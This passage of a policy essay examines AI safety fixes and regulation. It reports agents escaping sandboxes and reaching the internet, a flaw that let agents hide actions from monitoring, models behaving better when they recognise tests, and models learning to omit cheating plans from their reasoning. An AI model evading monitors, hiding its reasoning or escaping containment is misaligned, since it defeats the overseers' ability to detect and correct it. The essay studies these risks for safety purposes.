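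The replay is weaker evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI expanded the system after seeing this attack. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

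Unlike a chemical, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Cheap tests do not solve this, because a developer may learn little more from a thousand tests that the model recognises than from one. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers track how often models notice that they are being tested and set levels that would block a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The claim that developers can compare fixes at an acceptable cost holds well for over-refusal and sycophancy, which models show openly, but it is doubtful for deliberate deception, however much developers spend.

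The tester's independence also matters. The makers of leaded petrol paid for decades of research on it, and an AI developer often makes the product, the fix and the test. The pilot that brings Apollo's specialists into OpenAI also includes three other outside assessors, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. For instance, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

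Even so, this arrangement is better than the one for leaded petrol, since OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against the company, not whether a different fix would have worked better, so someone would still have to commission that comparison.

### Waiting while models cause harm

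After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acted without waiting for a full comparison and stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of executing code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because its forthcoming Astra model seemed likely to be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing it covered. OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety and alignment research into the secured environments, which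 suggests that the restrictions had delayed that work too.

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed on 1 October.

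The pause gave OpenAI time to test its defences while the models could do little harm. The earlier formula for how long to wait still applies, but the harm during the wait is now the harm that remains under the interim measure plus the downsides of the measure itself.

In the invented solvent example, the rate of harm was 100 originally, 60 with the quick fix and 35 with a better one. Suppose the same figures apply to a model that lasts 13 weeks, and that the comparison has a one-in-five chance of finding the better fix. If harm continues at 100 during the comparison, the developer should wait no longer than about ten days. If an interim measure lowers it to 70, the limit rises to about a month. If the measure lowers it below 55, there is no limit, because even a long wait does less harm than the quick fix.

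Some AI researchers defend waiting even without an interim measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for research on highly capable AI, describes an "evidence dilemma": severe harms call for precaution, but the technology is new and changes quickly. For each risk, researchers can act now or wait until they know more, when fixes are much easier to design. The plan assumes that if safety research speeds up too, researchers will foresee the deferred risks before they cause harm. That is a lot to assume, because OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown why sandboxes alone are not enough for highly capable models, and in that case the harm came first.

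In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". This is close to the Late Lessons editors' warning against paralysis by analysis. His advice is sound for measures that a government can easily revise, such as reporting duties, but riskier for a rule that requires a whole industry to use one technique.

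### Marking AI content and auditing developers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a "machine-readable format", so that software can recognise it. The Act does not say which technology counts, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki. In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for marking and labelling (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Many companies will probably follow it for that reason, which would bring the law closer to mandating particular techniques. The EU has extended the deadline for the marking duty to 2 December 2026, according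 to another law firm, Reed Smith.

A shared approach helps here because marks are of little use if nobody else's software can read them. Its likely side effect is misplaced trust, which a count of marked images would miss. If people learn that AI content carries a mark, they may start to trust anything without one, including fakes from tools whose makers ignore the law. Shoppers can make a similar mistake by assuming that a "BPA-free" bottle is safe. Researchers could cheaply test whether people reason this way about images by showing them unmarked fakes with and without an explanation of the marking scheme.

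Illinois chose to regulate the process. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, made it the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences between the three states' laws. Developers must publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks, and those with more than 500 million dollars in revenue must also hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the audits begin in 2028 and that penalties reach 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the 500 million dollar threshold.

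Because each developer writes its own plan, a bad fix at one company need not spread to the others, and nobody has to guess today which technique will work in 2028. But a company could pass a compliance audit by faithfully following a plan that overlooks a side effect. An industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also objects that no standard audit methods or accredited auditors exist yet, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, considers this a legitimate concern. Legislators could reduce the first problem by requiring each plan to list the fixes the developer considered, the side effects it tested for and the reasons for its choice. Auditors could check such a list without deciding which fix was best.

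OpenAI has proposed a limit based on a measured result. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want shared standards to cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and want companies to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the thresholds would rest on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so the other evaluations would have to measure those gains. Otherwise, companies could stay within the limit and make their models more capable through reasoning, much as solvent makers met California's smog limits with hexane. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published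 perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run that trains the most advanced ("frontier") models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposed guidelines do not cover the use of models after training.

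*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes several checks that the proposal places on the people running the training. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team must reply. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The dissent is the most relevant to regrettable substitution because it gives someone outside the project a formal reason to look for harm that the team did not measure, and a groundwater chemist with that job in 1979 might have stopped MTBE.

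Another guideline, from OpenAI, is that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring systems read it for signs of misconduct. A developer who finds a model planning to cheat could let the automated grader see the reasoning and give such plans a low score, but the model might then learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. Because the model would write about cheating less often, the fix could look like a complete success even though the developer had lost one of the best ways to notice cheating.

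Developers can break the rule by accident. OpenAI reported that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. It found no clear damage to its ability to monitor those models, and Redwood Research, which reviewed the report, mostly agreed with the analysis.

By November OpenAI was using safety cases, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its new requirements slow the release of models. thezvi, an outsider, thinks the guidelines are a good list and would greatly improve on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of known risks, which is a fair concern, since the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer was unknown when companies adopted them. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard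 stops it. The guidelines do not appear to require a developer to compare several fixes, though a dissenter could ask why the team had not done so.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning will not by itself preserve it as evidence. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on data from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Models that predict text better can also do more without writing their reasoning down. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. According to TNW (2026), about forty researchers, including Pachocki, asked developers in July 2025 to consider how easily they could monitor a model when deciding whether to train or release it. Developers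 who did so would have to check whether ordinary improvements, as well as safety fixes, make models harder to monitor.
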